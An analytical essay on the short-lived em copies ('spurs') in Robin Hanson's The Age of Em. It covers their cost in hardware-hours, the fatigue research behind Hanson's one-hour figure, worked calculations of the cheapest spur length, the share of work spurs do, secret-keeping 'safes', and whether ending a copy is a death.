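# How long and how many: short-lived copies ("spurs") in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

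## What a spur is

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy in which computer models of particular human brains do nearly all the work. He calls such a model an "em", short for brain emulation. He expects most ems to be "spurs", temporary copies of a working em made for a short task. When the task is over, a spur either stops running or retires.

### Ems, copies and speeds

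In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared a brain to an old program that someone wants to use on a new computer. One approach is to watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that works the same way. The other is to write an emulator, which imitates the old computer on the new one so that the program can run without anyone having to understand it. An em comes from the second approach. Engineers scan a person's brain and run a model with the same connections on fast hardware, and the model behaves as that person would, with the same habits and memories.

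Hanson assumes that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. A firm that wants an em to do an hour of filing therefore has to run a whole person, rather than a mind stripped down to the parts needed for filing.

Copying an em is easy because its state at any moment is just data. A machine reads out that data and loads it into blank hardware, creating a second em with exactly the same memories. Their experiences diverge from then on, but both remember agreeing to be copied. In Hanson's account, an em should therefore enter a copy event ready to take on any of the resulting roles, and each copy learns its role only afterwards. Typically one of them continues the old job and the old life. It is called the "original" because of that role, not because its mind is any different.

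Ems can also run at different speeds. A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson takes to be typical for working ems, and a milli-em runs at one thousandth of human speed. Subjective time, the time an em experiences, can therefore differ from clock time. For a kilo-em, one subjective hour takes 3.6 seconds of clock time.

Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, probably over a range of at least a million times above and below the human rate. The hardware calculates one brain state after another. An em at double speed needs twice as many of these calculations per second, and since the hardware is very parallel, that takes about twice as much of it. If an em at speed *s* costs *k* × *s* per clock hour, then running it for *t* clock hours costs *k* × *s* × *t*. Since *s* × *t* is the subjective time the em lives through, a subjective hour costs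 about the same whether it takes four seconds or four weeks on the clock. The cost of running one em for one subjective hour can be called a hardware-hour. A spur's cost therefore depends on how many subjective hours it runs and hardly at all on its speed.

### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

In Hanson's main scenario, copying costs money but nobody prevents it. He had worked out what this means for wages two decades before the book. In his essay *If Uploads Come First* (Extropy, 1994), he describes a contract lawyer who has become an "upload", his word at the time for an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care either way whether there are more of her, and she would keep her own job, spouse and possessions, so she only has to decide whether the copy would find its life worth living. It plausibly would if a lawyer's wage more than covers its keep, and it could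 even start out in debt for its own hardware and pay off the loan.

So she agrees. The same reasoning applies to each later offer, and every new lawyer lowers the wage for contract law slightly. She stops only when it reaches the lowest wage she would accept. Even if most uploads refused, a few willing ones could fill the market. Wages for contract lawyers fall to near the minimum accepted by the capable upload lawyer willing to work for the least, and copies of that upload make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers.

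In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for em jobs, with 1,000 useful mind tweaks available, almost all wages will lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and its supporting utilities. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein 2016), he said more loosely that wages "barely cover the cost for an em to exist". The book's figure is safer for calculations because it allows for wages well above that cost. Hanson grants that strong global coordination to restrict copying could stop wages from falling, but he thinks the degree of surveillance required would be hard to manage.

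When pay is this close to the cost of hardware, how a worker spends its running time matters a lot. A lasting em rests and takes leisure on the same hardware it works on, and an hour of rest costs as much to run as an hour of work.

### The definition and its edges

In his summary of the chapter on work, Hanson defines spurs as "copies created at workday's start, and retired or ended by its conclusion". He adds that ems are comfortable making spurs, and that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. A retired copy stops working but keeps running, usually at a much slower speed, while an ended copy stops running for good without passing its memories on.

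Hanson supposes that ems work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, so the definition limits a spur's working life to about 12 subjective hours, or 43 seconds of clock time for a kilo-em. He thinks many spur tasks take only one subjective hour. Taken literally, the first half of the definition would exclude a copy made at noon for a job that can't wait until morning, though Hanson seems to have no reason to exclude it. Only the deadline seems to matter, so a spur is better understood as a copy of an em that is made for a short task and ends or retires by the close of its workday.

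Spurs are easy to confuse with three other kinds of em. A lasting copy takes on its own role and keeps it for a career that Hanson told Klein might last a subjective century. An archived copy is a stored state that isn't running, so it experiences nothing until someone wakes it, perhaps to offer it a new job. Ems can afford to save such a copy at least every five subjective minutes. A retiree is running but has no work. Most retire after a long career because minds grow inflexible with age and lose out to younger competitors.

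A copy that someone makes for an hour and then ends is clearly a spur.

A copy that works for one day and then slows down for good is also a spur, though less obviously, since it may still be running long after its job is forgotten. Hanson described spurs to Klein as "short-lived", which fits this copy only if "life" means working life. Its retirement can be cheap because, as the algebra above shows, it experiences less per clock hour. A kilo-em that drops to human speed costs a thousandth as much per clock hour and has a thousandth as much experience. Hanson notes that a slow retiree's prospects depend on how long em civilisation stays stable, and he suggests that the em era might last only a year or two on the clock. A spur that retired to milli-em speed at the start of such an era and didn't outlast it would get between 9 and 18 subjective hours of retirement.

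At the slowest speeds, retiring is nearly the same as being archived. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* used the prices of hard disks and memory to estimate how slowly very slow ems might run. On its middle estimate, an em running at such a speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year, with a range from an hour to a thousand years. In practice, that em would jump straight to whatever comes after the em economy. Depending on the speed, then, "the spur retired" can mean that it has a long old age or that it is very close to being switched off with an option to resume.

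The last case, a copy made for a job lasting years, is not a spur, even if everyone involved knows from the outset that the copy will end when the job does. Hanson expects whole teams in mass labour markets to be created together and to end or retire together, so lasting workers also end on schedule, and spurs differ from them in having a deadline of a single workday.

### Ending, retiring and merging

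In Hanson's main scenario, a spur can't merge with the em it was copied from, though people sometimes imagine that it does. Merging would combine the two copies' memories in one mind. Hanson raises this possibility in a late chapter on variations, alongside quantum computing and stronger global governance. Ems in the main scenario can read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states, but this falls far short of acquiring another em's memories.

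Two other things Hanson writes about spurs make sense only if spurs don't merge back into their originals. First, he says the drawback of spurs is that they save money but forgo the chance to learn from their tasks. Much of that loss would disappear if the original could absorb a spur's memories at the end of the day. Second, he gives spurs jobs that require forgetting, where merging would reveal the secrets they had learned. Police spurs can study private information and report only the legal violations they find. An em who can't reveal a secret can put a spur of its own and a spur of the listener into a "safe", let them talk it over, and let out a single bit, which in effect indicates whether the listener would agree if it knew the secret.

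In Hanson's account, a spur may retire instead of being deleted. In the chapter on work he writes "retired or ended", and he gave Klein the same two outcomes a month after publication. His summary of the book's opening chapter can suggest that every spur is deleted, because it describes most ems as temporary copies "that will be deleted after finishing a short task". This seems to be a shortened version of the same view. He doesn't say what share of spurs would retire.

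The Age of Em was published in hardback in June 2016. A revised paperback followed in June 2018, with four new sections, 18 per cent more text and 42 per cent more citations. Hanson's chapter summaries on the book's website follow the first edition's section list, so his figures for spurs are those of 2016, and "the book" below means that edition. On the same site, he promotes the revision's added length and citations, and mentions no change of mind about merging.

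### Where the idea came from

Hanson's 1994 essay in Extropy already describes a gamble in which a new copy might earn a great deal, but will more probably go broke and be "evicted" from the hardware it runs on. Some people would refuse the gamble, he writes, because eviction looks to them like death, while others would mind it about as much as forgetting a drunken party. He expects competition to favour the second attitude.

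This is close to a spur, but the copy is evicted because its venture failed. If the venture had worked, the copy would have gone on living and prospered. A spur is meant to stop even when its task goes perfectly well. The essay also has no named class of short-term workers. Its typical copy is another contract lawyer, with a career ahead and a loan to repay. Hanson placed merging after the upload era, along with splitting off "partials" of minds, so the book's main scenario is consistent with what he thought 22 years earlier.

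He returned to the subject in a conference paper, *Economics of brain emulation* (Hanson, 2008), and in a book chapter, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), whose topics include clans, the families of copies that descend from one scanned human. He was using the word "spur" by early 2016 at the latest. His tentative table of contents for *The Age of Em* (2016), from when Oxford University Press still planned to publish the book in March, has sections called "Spurs" and "Spur Uses" in the chapter on work.

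### The condition about other AI

All of Hanson's estimates about spurs depend on ems arriving before other artificial intelligence reaches human level. He assumes that when ems come, other AI will be "less than halfway to human level abilities", which leaves a substantial era of high demand for em labour. Without that assumption there may be no such era, because nobody would pay to run a spur if ordinary software could do an hour's task for less than the cost of an hour on the spur's hardware. Hanson based the assumption on his reading of the pace of AI research. In a TED talk, *What Would Happen If We Upload Our Brains to Computers?*, he said that at past rates of progress the ordinary route to human-level software "may take centuries".

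In 2026 the order looks reversed, with AI ahead of emulation. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the AI Singularity "has already started" and doesn't expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* (2026) reports that emulation has got as far as a partial model of a worm, which reproduces basic movement but cannot learn, and predicts that human-level AI will come first.

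Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk in Puerto Rico called *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026). His fullest defence of it is an earlier blog post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. In the book he had given at least a 5 per cent chance, unconditionally, that his analysis would usefully inform the future, and at least 30 per cent if his key assumptions held. In the post he raised the unconditional figure to 80 per cent. He argued that other software beats humans partly because it runs on better hardware, and that ems, running on the same hardware, could win back many jobs and hold them for a long time. He thought the book would remain "pretty relevant" even if ems earned only a tenth of world income. He made an exception for a scenario he called "pretty crazy", in which a single team finds a few key insights that quickly yield software better than everyone else's at nearly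 all mental work.

His claims about spurs could still hold after that retreat to a tenth of world income, since they concern how ems divide work among themselves. But other software seems likely to undercut ems first on short, self-contained tasks, which are the tasks he gives to spurs.

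## How long a spur runs

Hanson allows a spur at most one workday of about 12 subjective hours, but he expects many to need only one hour.

At least one of his examples falls between the two. In a talk about the book, Hanson described an em plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. In fact, whenever the plumber is ready for work, a thousand copies are made, each does a two-hour job, and one continues to the next day. If they are kilo-ems, the job takes 7.2 seconds of real time.

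By Hanson's definition, a spur does not work past the end of its workday, but accounts of the book may describe copies that do. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines a firm that makes a thousand copies of a well-rested em every morning, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. The example is Alexander's own, and its copies work twice as long as Hanson's workday.

### From fatigue to the hour

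The reason for the workday limit is that a copy that stops before bedtime never uses hardware for sleep. Hanson bases the hour on research into how quickly people tire. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he says that fatigue reduces mental performance by about 0.1 per cent per minute and that rest restores it by 1 per cent per minute. He infers that breaks need to take up roughly a tenth of the workday, with "not much more than an hour or two" between them. Firms will therefore design many em tasks to take about an hour, and many spurs will last about that long. A fresh copy can then finish its task in one sitting and stop at about the time it would have needed a rest.

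Ten minutes of work lowers performance by 1 per cent and one minute of rest restores it, so a worker who wants to stay fresh has to rest for one minute in every eleven. This is 9 per cent of the time, or roughly a tenth.

These rates don't determine how often the breaks come, though. A minute's rest after every ten minutes of work fits them as well as six minutes after every hour or twelve after every two hours. Hanson needs another premise to get "an hour or two", perhaps that it takes a while to get back into a task after a break, or that work isn't worth paying for once performance has dropped by some amount. At his rate, performance would be down 6 per cent after an hour and 12 per cent after two. Or he may have taken the spacing directly from the research.

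### The evidence on fatigue

Hanson cites two works for the passage. *Momentary work recovery* (Trougakos and Hideg, 2009) reviews research on breaks within the workday and proposes a theory of how they help. It distinguishes breaks that give some respite from breaks spent on chores. It also distinguishes two kinds of psychological resource, "regulatory" and "affective", which correspond roughly to self-control and mood. In this theory, breaks change the level of these resources, which then affects exhaustion and performance. The abstract gives no rate of fatigue or recovery and describes no new experiment. If Hanson's rates come from this chapter, they probably go back to an earlier study that it reviews.

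His other citation is Alvanchi and colleagues (2012), an engineering paper on working hours in construction. Most ems work in virtual offices, so it's unclear how well the paper's results would apply to them.

Newer research supports the general idea that people get worse at a mental task over time and that breaks help. Gilsoul, Libertiaux and Collette, in *Cognitive fatigue in young, middle-aged, and older*, compared people who worked with and without breaks. They tracked τ (tau), a parameter of reaction times that grows when more of a person's responses are unusually slow. In every age group, τ rose with time on the task for people without breaks but stayed constant for people who had them. The consistency across ages is relevant because Hanson expects most ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more.

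Evidence from offices is more mixed. *The impact of within-day work breaks on daily recovery processes*, a study of Chinese white-collar employees, linked breaks to less fatigue and better mood when researchers questioned people before and after each break. A design without the questions before the break found no significant effect, and a design based on regular intervals gave mixed results. Allwork.Space reports that Patricia Albulescu, Coralia Sulea and their colleagues found people more energetic when they took breaks of ten minutes or less, but couldn't conclude that these breaks improved their work. In the same article Trougakos, who co-wrote the chapter Hanson cites, says that tired people put in more and more effort to keep performing. If so, some fatigue wouldn't reduce output for a while, and an employer who pays only for output would have less reason to replace a tired worker.

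The assumption of a steady decline looks weaker still. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked military participants to watch a large clock for up to two hours and spot when its hand occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. According to The Conversation's *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers*, their performance dropped sharply within the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually. Schubert and Wang also describe performance that "decays quickly" in an experiment with five ten-minute work periods, though their task demanded a lot of attention. For work like this, even an hour may be too long for a spur.

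Other jobs seem to allow longer stretches but need more rest than Hanson supposes. *Time to Get Some Rest*, from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes Baucells and Zhao's mathematical model of fatigue. Workplace Insight (2017) gives their example of someone marking exams for ten hours. With three breaks allowed, the best plan is to work for two hours, rest for 45 minutes, and then alternate 105-minute stretches with further 45-minute breaks. This spacing is close to Hanson's, but if the day is still ten hours long, the breaks take up more than a fifth of it, over twice the share Hanson assumes. Baucells and Zhao derived the plan from assumptions about fatigue that they consider reasonable, not from measurements.

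Schumann et al. (2022) conclude that the theory and methods for studying how rest restores attention are still lacking, despite many published papers. The field therefore probably can't supply one rate of fatigue and one rate of recovery for all office work.

Being a spur might itself affect how fast a worker tires. According to the article in The Conversation, mental fatigue is largely psychological and people can reduce it by setting goals. A spur has a single clear goal, and its end is in sight. It also does one task, while its original may move between several. Klevak, Buckholtz and Poldrack (2025) write in *The effect of task switching on cognitive fatigue* that little is known about how such switching affects fatigue. They measure fatigue by how much money people will pay to rest after mental effort, which is close to what an em's employer would want to know.

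### The cheapest length

If we assume anyway that Hanson's rates are right, we can calculate how long a spur should run. The calculations in the rest of this part are illustrations, not Hanson's own.

A fresh spur starts at full performance and loses 0.1 per cent of it per minute. After *T* minutes its average loss is half its final loss, so it has produced *T* − 0.0005*T*² minutes' worth of full output. Each spur also needs *h* extra minutes of running time for the handover, when it reads its instructions and writes up its results for whoever comes next. The firm pays for *T* + *h* minutes in all. If the spurs are very short, too much of this goes on handovers, and if they are very long, too much goes on tired work. The cost per unit of output is lowest at

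*T* = −*h* + √(*h*² + *h*/0.0005).

| Handover (minutes) | Cheapest length of a spur (minutes) | Hardware-hours per hour of full output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 1.05 |
| 1.9 | 60 | 1.06 |
| 4.5 | 91 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 95 | 1.11 |

Hanson's hour is the best length if a handover takes just under two minutes. That seems plausible for a self-contained job, because the spur remembers everything its original knew when it was copied. Two minutes seems much too short for a spur that has to take over a half-finished negotiation from another spur, whose memories it doesn't share. Slate Star Codex has a good example of a self-contained job, a surgeon whose work doesn't carry over from day to day. When the surgeon tires, it finishes the current operation, and the hospital then deletes it and starts a rested copy for the next patient.

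A spur's length matters little within a fairly wide range. With a handover of 1.9 minutes, half-hour and two-hour spurs both use 1.08 hardware-hours per hour of full output, against 1.06 for one-hour spurs. Working 12 hours without a break uses much more, at 1.57.

But a spur that stays all day can take breaks. If it rests for one minute in every eleven, the firm pays for eleven minutes of hardware and gets about ten minutes of full output, so each hour of full output takes about 1.1 hardware-hours. Replacing tired spurs is cheaper only when a handover takes less than about 4.5 minutes. With a 4.5-minute handover, the cheapest spur lasts 91 minutes, so fatigue gives no reason to make a spur for two hours, as the plumber does. Two hours would be the best length for a spur that gets replaced only if a handover took about 8 minutes, and then it would be cheaper to keep one spur and let it rest.

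This comparison somewhat favors resting, because it assumes that a one-minute break is as restful per minute as a longer one. If the spur works for an hour and then rests for six minutes, its cost rises to 1.13, and replacing it is cheaper if the handover takes no more than about 8 minutes.

Either way, hourly spurs save little. With a 1.9-minute handover, they save about 3 per cent compared with a day-long spur that rests for one minute in every eleven. Even if handovers took no time or resources, the saving would be only 9 per cent. Nearly all of Hanson's two- or threefold saving must therefore come from skipping sleep and leisure, and a day-long spur skips those too. The day-long spur also keeps whatever it learned in its first hour, an advantage not included in these figures.

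A different pattern of fatigue changes the answer more. Suppose that on a task like Mackworth's clock, performance falls steadily by 10 per cent over the first half-hour and then stays level. Leaving rest aside, if a handover takes less than about 1.7 minutes, the firm should replace each spur before the half-hour is up. If it takes longer, the firm should let the spur work until the end of the day, because a new spur would only go through the same decline. An hour isn't the best length in either case.

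Ems may also tire more slowly than the people in these studies. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that firms copying only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans should pick the most "robot-like" ones, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He was criticising Hanson's picture of em life in general, but his point also applies to fatigue, and Hanson himself expects ems to be gritty workaholics. If selection halved the rate at which ems tire, the most efficient spur length with a one-minute handover would rise from 44 minutes to 62.

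So fatigue gives firms a modest reason to cut long jobs into pieces that a fresh copy can finish in one sitting, provided the pieces need little explaining, but it doesn't favor an hour over other lengths. How long most short spurs run probably depends more on the length of the task. In his talk, Hanson describes ems splitting off copies to stand in line at a government office, and a president splitting off a copy for anyone who wants a meeting. These copies stop because their task is done, whether or not they are tired.

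### How exact the hour is meant to be

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander quotes the passage on fatigue as an example of what he finds odd about the book. He says Hanson typically makes a very general statement about something that sounds impossible to measure, adds a curt reference that turns out to confirm it, and then draws out every corollary. Alexander liked the book a great deal, but he found the level of detail weird for a forecast and began to wonder "whether Hanson was putting me on".

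He is arguably too easy on Hanson about the fatigue rates. He doesn't dispute the references and objects mainly to how much Hanson builds on them. But a review of theory and a paper on construction work are weak support for two exact rates, and the clock test is evidence against a steady rate.

Hanson went into such detail to resist the temptation to think about the future too abstractly, and he hoped the result would read like a history text or a business casebook. His conclusion about spurs is less definite than the numbers he starts from, since he says only that "many" of them are "likely" to last about an hour.

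He also doesn't claim much certainty for the scenario as a whole. The book gives an unconditional 5 per cent chance that the analysis will be useful (Alexander quotes 10, perhaps from a different edition), and *Why Age of Em Will Happen* gives 80 per cent. The analysis could be useful even if spurs typically lasted 20 minutes or three hours. His interviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* notes that he puts the odds of the forecast being right in every detail at less than one in a thousand.

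## How many spurs there are and how much of the work they do

Hanson gives rough figures for how long spurs last and how much they save, but he says only that their number is large. "At any one time, most ems are spurs," he writes in the introduction to *The Age of Em*. He adds in his chapter summaries that spurs do most em work. He doesn't give the number of spurs per task or their percentage of all labour in either place.

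Hanson probably doesn't have a single ratio of spurs to other workers in mind. He suggests that if employers want more work from one sex than the other, the two partners in a couple could use "different ratios of spurs to other workers". Suppose employers want three hours of women's work for every two hours of men's. A couple who each work 12 hours a day could supply that if the woman also split off six one-hour spurs a day.

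### Where the saving comes from

Hanson's figures for working hours reproduce his factor of two or three, which he doesn't derive in the summaries. A lasting em that works 12 hours of a 24-hour subjective day uses two hardware-hours for each hour worked, and one that works 8 hours uses three. A spur that does nothing but work uses one hardware-hour for each hour worked.

Both workdays fit what Hanson says about em life. Twelve hours is his guess, and he writes in the *Introduction* that most ems work "half or more of their waking hours", which is at least 8 hours for someone awake 16 hours a day. He may have reached the factor in some other way, but this derivation uses only assumptions he already makes.

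A firm can't get the same saving by speeding up an em's time off. Slate Star Codex mentions running an em a thousand times faster during a week's holiday, so that it is back at work after a thousandth of a week. That saves clock time but no hardware-hours, since a subjective hour uses about as many hardware-hours at any speed.

The original also uses hardware during its nights and evenings. If an original works 12 hours a day and splits off 48 one-hour spurs, equal to four more workdays, together they use 72 hardware-hours for 60 hours of work. Five lasting ems would use 120 hardware-hours for the same work, so the group cuts hardware use by a factor of 1.67. It would need 216 spurs a day to reach 1.9. If the original works 8 hours, 48 spurs bring the factor to 2.33. Hanson's factor is therefore the saving on each extra hour of work, and a firm gets close to it overall only if it uses very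 many spurs for each original.

### The price in learning

Spurs don't merge with their originals, so whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends, unless the spur writes it down. A lasting em is the better choice when what it would learn in an hour of work is worth more than the hardware time a spur would save. For each hour of work, a spur saves one hardware-hour if lasting ems work 12 hours a day, and two if they work 8.

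A task doesn't have to teach an em much to be worth giving to a lasting em instead of a spur. For example, an hour's work might teach an em a trick that takes one minute off every later task of the same kind. With a 12-hour workday, giving that hour to a lasting em uses one more hardware-hour than giving it to a spur. The em can then split off spurs who already know the trick, and after 60 tasks they have saved the extra hour.

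But only one em has to learn it. If 48 lasting ems did the day's work instead, the firm might pay for all 48 to learn the same trick. Hanson similarly notes that preparation and training get cheaper when one em goes through them and many copies benefit. If the original does some of the work itself, each new batch of spurs starts with everything the original has learned so far. So the firm loses little when the spurs' tasks resemble the original's, but much more when the spurs learn something different from each task.

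Hanson expects most ems to be near their most productive age, when more experience no longer makes them better workers on the whole. He also thinks that minds grow inflexible with experience, so an original who hands an hour of dull work to a spur avoids an hour of ageing. The two- or threefold saving doesn't include this benefit.

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a firm that takes the saving almost as far as it can go. One em, the "trunk", spends every day on holiday while a thousand copies of it work 24-hour shifts. Alexander expects the copies to work cheerfully because they all remember a life of constant holidays. At any moment 99.9 per cent of the firm's ems are working, so it uses 1,001 hardware-days for 1,000 days of work.

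The happy memories have a basis in the book, since Hanson expects ems at their most productive age to remember a good deal of recent leisure. The 24-hour shift is harder to defend, because if performance fell by 0.1 per cent per minute, a copy that took no breaks would produce nothing after 1,000 minutes, or just under 17 hours.

In this example, each day's copies also start out knowing no more about the job than the previous day's did, because the trunk never does the job and the copies that do it don't last. Alexander's surgeon could work this way for a while but would never get better at surgery. A sensible firm would presumably send the trunk to work now and then.

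### What "most" could mean

Hanson's claims that most ems are spurs and that spurs do most of the work could refer to quite different proportions. In the example with 48 one-hour spurs, the spurs make up 98 per cent of the ems who existed that day. They do 80 per cent of the work but live only 67 per cent of the subjective hours, because the original also sleeps and rests.

The table compares this with some other cases, including the plumber from Hanson's talk.

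| Example | Share of work | Share of hours lived | Share of ems who existed that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 one-hour spurs; original works 12 hours | 67% | 50% | 96% |
| 48 one-hour spurs; original works 12 hours | 80% | 67% | 98% |
| Four 12-hour spurs; original works 12 hours | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Hanson's plumber: 999 two-hour spurs; original works 2 hours | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Alexander's firm: 1,000 day-long copies; original doesn't work | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

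The last column depends heavily on how finely an em divides its work, and descriptions of the book vary on this. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) mentions working lives as short as a few minutes. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives a figure of a couple of subjective hours, and Hanson writes of "a several hour task" in the *Introduction*. The same 48 hours of work could occupy 576 spurs for five minutes each or 12 spurs for four hours each.

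The middle column fits Hanson's phrase "at any one time", because if spurs and originals run at the same speed, the spurs' average share of the ems running at a given moment equals their share of the hours lived. That share exceeds half only if spurs live more than 24 hours in total for every day in an original's life. They then do more than two-thirds of the work if the original works 12 hours a day, and more than three-quarters if it works 8. So his claim about the population implies a larger share of labour than "most em work" does by itself. His statements don't support a more precise figure than these fractions, which leave out retirees and anyone else who isn't working.

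Differences in speed could make spurs' share of the work differ from their share of the population. Hanson expects em speeds to fall into classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below. If the 48 spurs ran one class faster than their original, each would finish in an eighth of the clock time. They would still do 80 per cent of the work, but would make up, on average, only 20 per cent of the ems running at any moment.

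Retirement would have the opposite effect on a headcount. If one of the 48 spurs retired each day and the others ended, the original would have 365 retired spurs after a subjective year. If retirees were counted as spurs, nearly all running ems would be spurs, even though the retirees did no work and used very little hardware.

An em might not notice many spurs, even in a population made up mainly of them. Hanson expects shared virtual spaces to hide spurs and retirees by default and show them on request.

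### Dividing up a job

The simplest reason to make many spurs is to do many things at once. In the *Introduction*, Hanson describes an em who plans and trains for a task, then splits into many copies who carry out the plan. The number of spurs depends on how many parts of the plan can be done at the same time.

Ems can also finish quickly by running faster. One very fast em could do 48 hours of work in the same clock time as the 48 spurs. It would live through about four subjective days, including nights, and use roughly 96 hardware-hours, compared with 48 for the spurs. But on the fourth day it would remember what it had done on the first. That makes speed more useful for work that requires one worker to keep track of the whole, and Hanson expects managers and programmers to run faster than other workers.

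He also says that spurs "interact more with each other". This may be partly because an hour of an original's time uses two or three hardware-hours, so when two busy ems need to meet, both can save hardware time by sending a spur.

### Keeping secrets

For some jobs, which Hanson says include counselling, auditing and law enforcement, an em makes a spur because the spur will forget. A client can get advice from a spur of its counsellor, knowing that the original counsellor will never hear about its troubles. A spur of an auditor or police officer can read all of a firm's records and report only its findings. Hanson thinks ems could use spurs this way to allow intrusive monitoring and still keep their privacy. The number of spurs depends on the number of clients or sets of records, since a spur that moved from one to the next would carry secrets with it.

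Retiring a spur is riskier in these jobs than in others, because a retired auditor still knows what it read. Someone would have to keep it isolated for as long as the secret mattered. Archive copies, which Hanson thinks will help the law establish what someone knew or intended, carry the same risk, so any copy of a confidential spur would have to be sealed. If there is no copy and the audit turns out to have missed a fraud, nobody can ask the auditor how it happened.

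Hanson's "safe" deals with a harder case, in which one em wants to convince another without revealing why. He describes the idea only in outline, so the steps have to be filled in. Suppose that a manager wants a colleague to vote for dropping a supplier, for a reason that it has promised to keep secret. The procedure might go like this:

1. The manager and the colleague each split off a spur. The colleague's spur has all of the colleague's memories and doubts.
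2. Both spurs enter the safe, a sealed system that can send out one yes or no and nothing else.
3. The manager's spur reveals the secret and presents its evidence. The colleague's spur questions it.
4. The colleague's spur decides whether it now agrees. It has to be the one that chooses the answer, since a "yes" from the manager's spur would prove nothing.
5. The safe sends out the answer, and both spurs end inside it.
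6. The colleague votes accordingly, without ever learning the reason.

The colleague can trust the answer as much as it trusts itself, because an hour earlier it and its spur were the same em. An hour's discussion takes two hardware-hours, plus whatever is needed to run the safe.

The colleague's spur could still fall for forged evidence. It can't call anyone to check a document, because the call might reveal the secret. Hanson expects ems to enter simulations that they can't tell from reality, so a convincing forgery might not be difficult to make. The colleague could reduce this risk by sending its own records into the safe with its spur, since only information leaving the safe could reveal the secret.

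A single bit can also give away a lot. If the question is whether the supplier is bankrupt, the answer reveals the secret. "Should we drop this supplier?" is safer, because there are many possible reasons for a yes. Repeated use reveals more, and 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. If the safe opened as soon as the spurs agreed, outsiders could also learn something from how long they had argued, so it should open at a fixed time.

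Hanson thinks rulers could use safes to reassure wary citizens, and could put their own spurs in positions that require a lot of trust. He expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages, and he expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families. A ruler with billions of subjects might therefore satisfy most of the workforce by using safes with just one spur from each of those clans.

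### Jobs for lasting ems

Spurs are poorly suited to training, because the employer is paying for the trainee's new memories. They are also poorly suited to long projects in which each decision depends on earlier ones. Hanson imagines a very fast individual or small team spending a subjective lifetime on a single software system. A spur could test one part of such a system, but it could hardly take charge of the design for an hour.

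Some arguments Hanson made about another subject also count against using spurs too widely. Alexander had predicted that firms would drug and alter ems until they thought only about the task in front of them. In his reply, Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson objected that a wandering mind helps a worker find hidden problems and opportunities, and that people who concentrate on immediate tasks often lose out to those who put effort into relationships and office politics. A spur's mind can wander too, but the spur has little time to follow up what it notices and can't build on an acquaintance it makes. An em who sent a spur to every meeting would save a lot of hardware but wouldn't get to know anyone there. Hanson foresees something like this for celebrities, who will be easy to meet but hard to impress enough that they remember you.

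Spurs are also difficult to motivate. A promotion means little to a worker who will be gone by the evening, so an employer would have to reward the original or the clan instead. Clans would be legally liable for what their members do, which gives them more reason to prevent crimes by spurs than to worry about an hour of careless work.

When a job depends on people who already know each other, firms can avoid part of the problem by copying a whole team at once. The copies start the day with years of shared memories and, at the end, lose only the ones they added that day.

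## Whether ending a spur is a death, and whether it is wrong

Hanson thinks that ending a spur isn't a death, because all that anyone loses is a few hours of memory. The ems in The Age of Em decide whether to end a spur by asking "Do I want to remember this?", not "Should I die?" But Hanson explains "end" as "die" when he writes about old ems, and he says that ems have much less fear than humans of "the death of the particular copy that they now are". So he needs a reason to treat a spur differently from a worker at the end of a long career.

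### The forgotten party

He gives his reason in the book's section "Defining Death" and in an essay from 2016, *Is Forgotten Party Death?* Suppose that someone drinks so much at a party that the next day they remember none of it. Hanson's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. When a spur ends, its original lives on with the same character and nearly all the same memories.
2. Only the spur's experience since the copying disappears.
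3. Someone who forgets a party loses about as much experience and doesn't die.
4. Losing those hours because a copy ended is no more a death than losing them because a brain didn't store them.

In the essay he supports the last step with an in-between case. An em goes to a party far away while a copy of its earlier state stays in storage at home. After the party, the em there stops and the stored one starts up. One could say that the em went out and forgot the evening, or that the original slept while its spur went to the party and ended. If both descriptions fit the same events, it seems arbitrary to say that only one of them describes a death.

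A critic who thinks that spurs die can reply that one died here too, because the em that danced isn't the one that started up at home. After an ordinary party, by contrast, the same brain that danced wakes up.

The claim about shared memories holds almost regardless of how long the copy runs. An em with a subjective age of 50 has lived for about 438,000 hours. An hour is one part in 438,000 of that, a 12-hour workday is one part in 36,500, and a year is one part in 50. Even after a year apart, the original still has about 98 per cent of the copy's past. If sharing that much were enough to rule out a death, ending almost no copy would count as one.

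The comparison with the party depends more on how long the spur lasts. It works well for an hour and tolerably for a day, since people do lose their memory of most of a day to drink or sedatives and nobody thinks they have died. It is weaker after a year, when a copy may have married or changed its politics. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who dies in a parachuting accident, is restored from a backup made five months earlier, and has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel thinks the loss of five months is something to mourn, and that going back to a backup from age five would be much more like death. He wonders whether death is a matter of degree.

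He applies the same test to promises. Suppose that after her last backup, Shriya promised to give some lectures. Perhaps the restored Shriya should give them if the gap is five months, but maybe not if it is five years. By that standard, an original should surely keep a promise that its spur made to a client 40 minutes ago.

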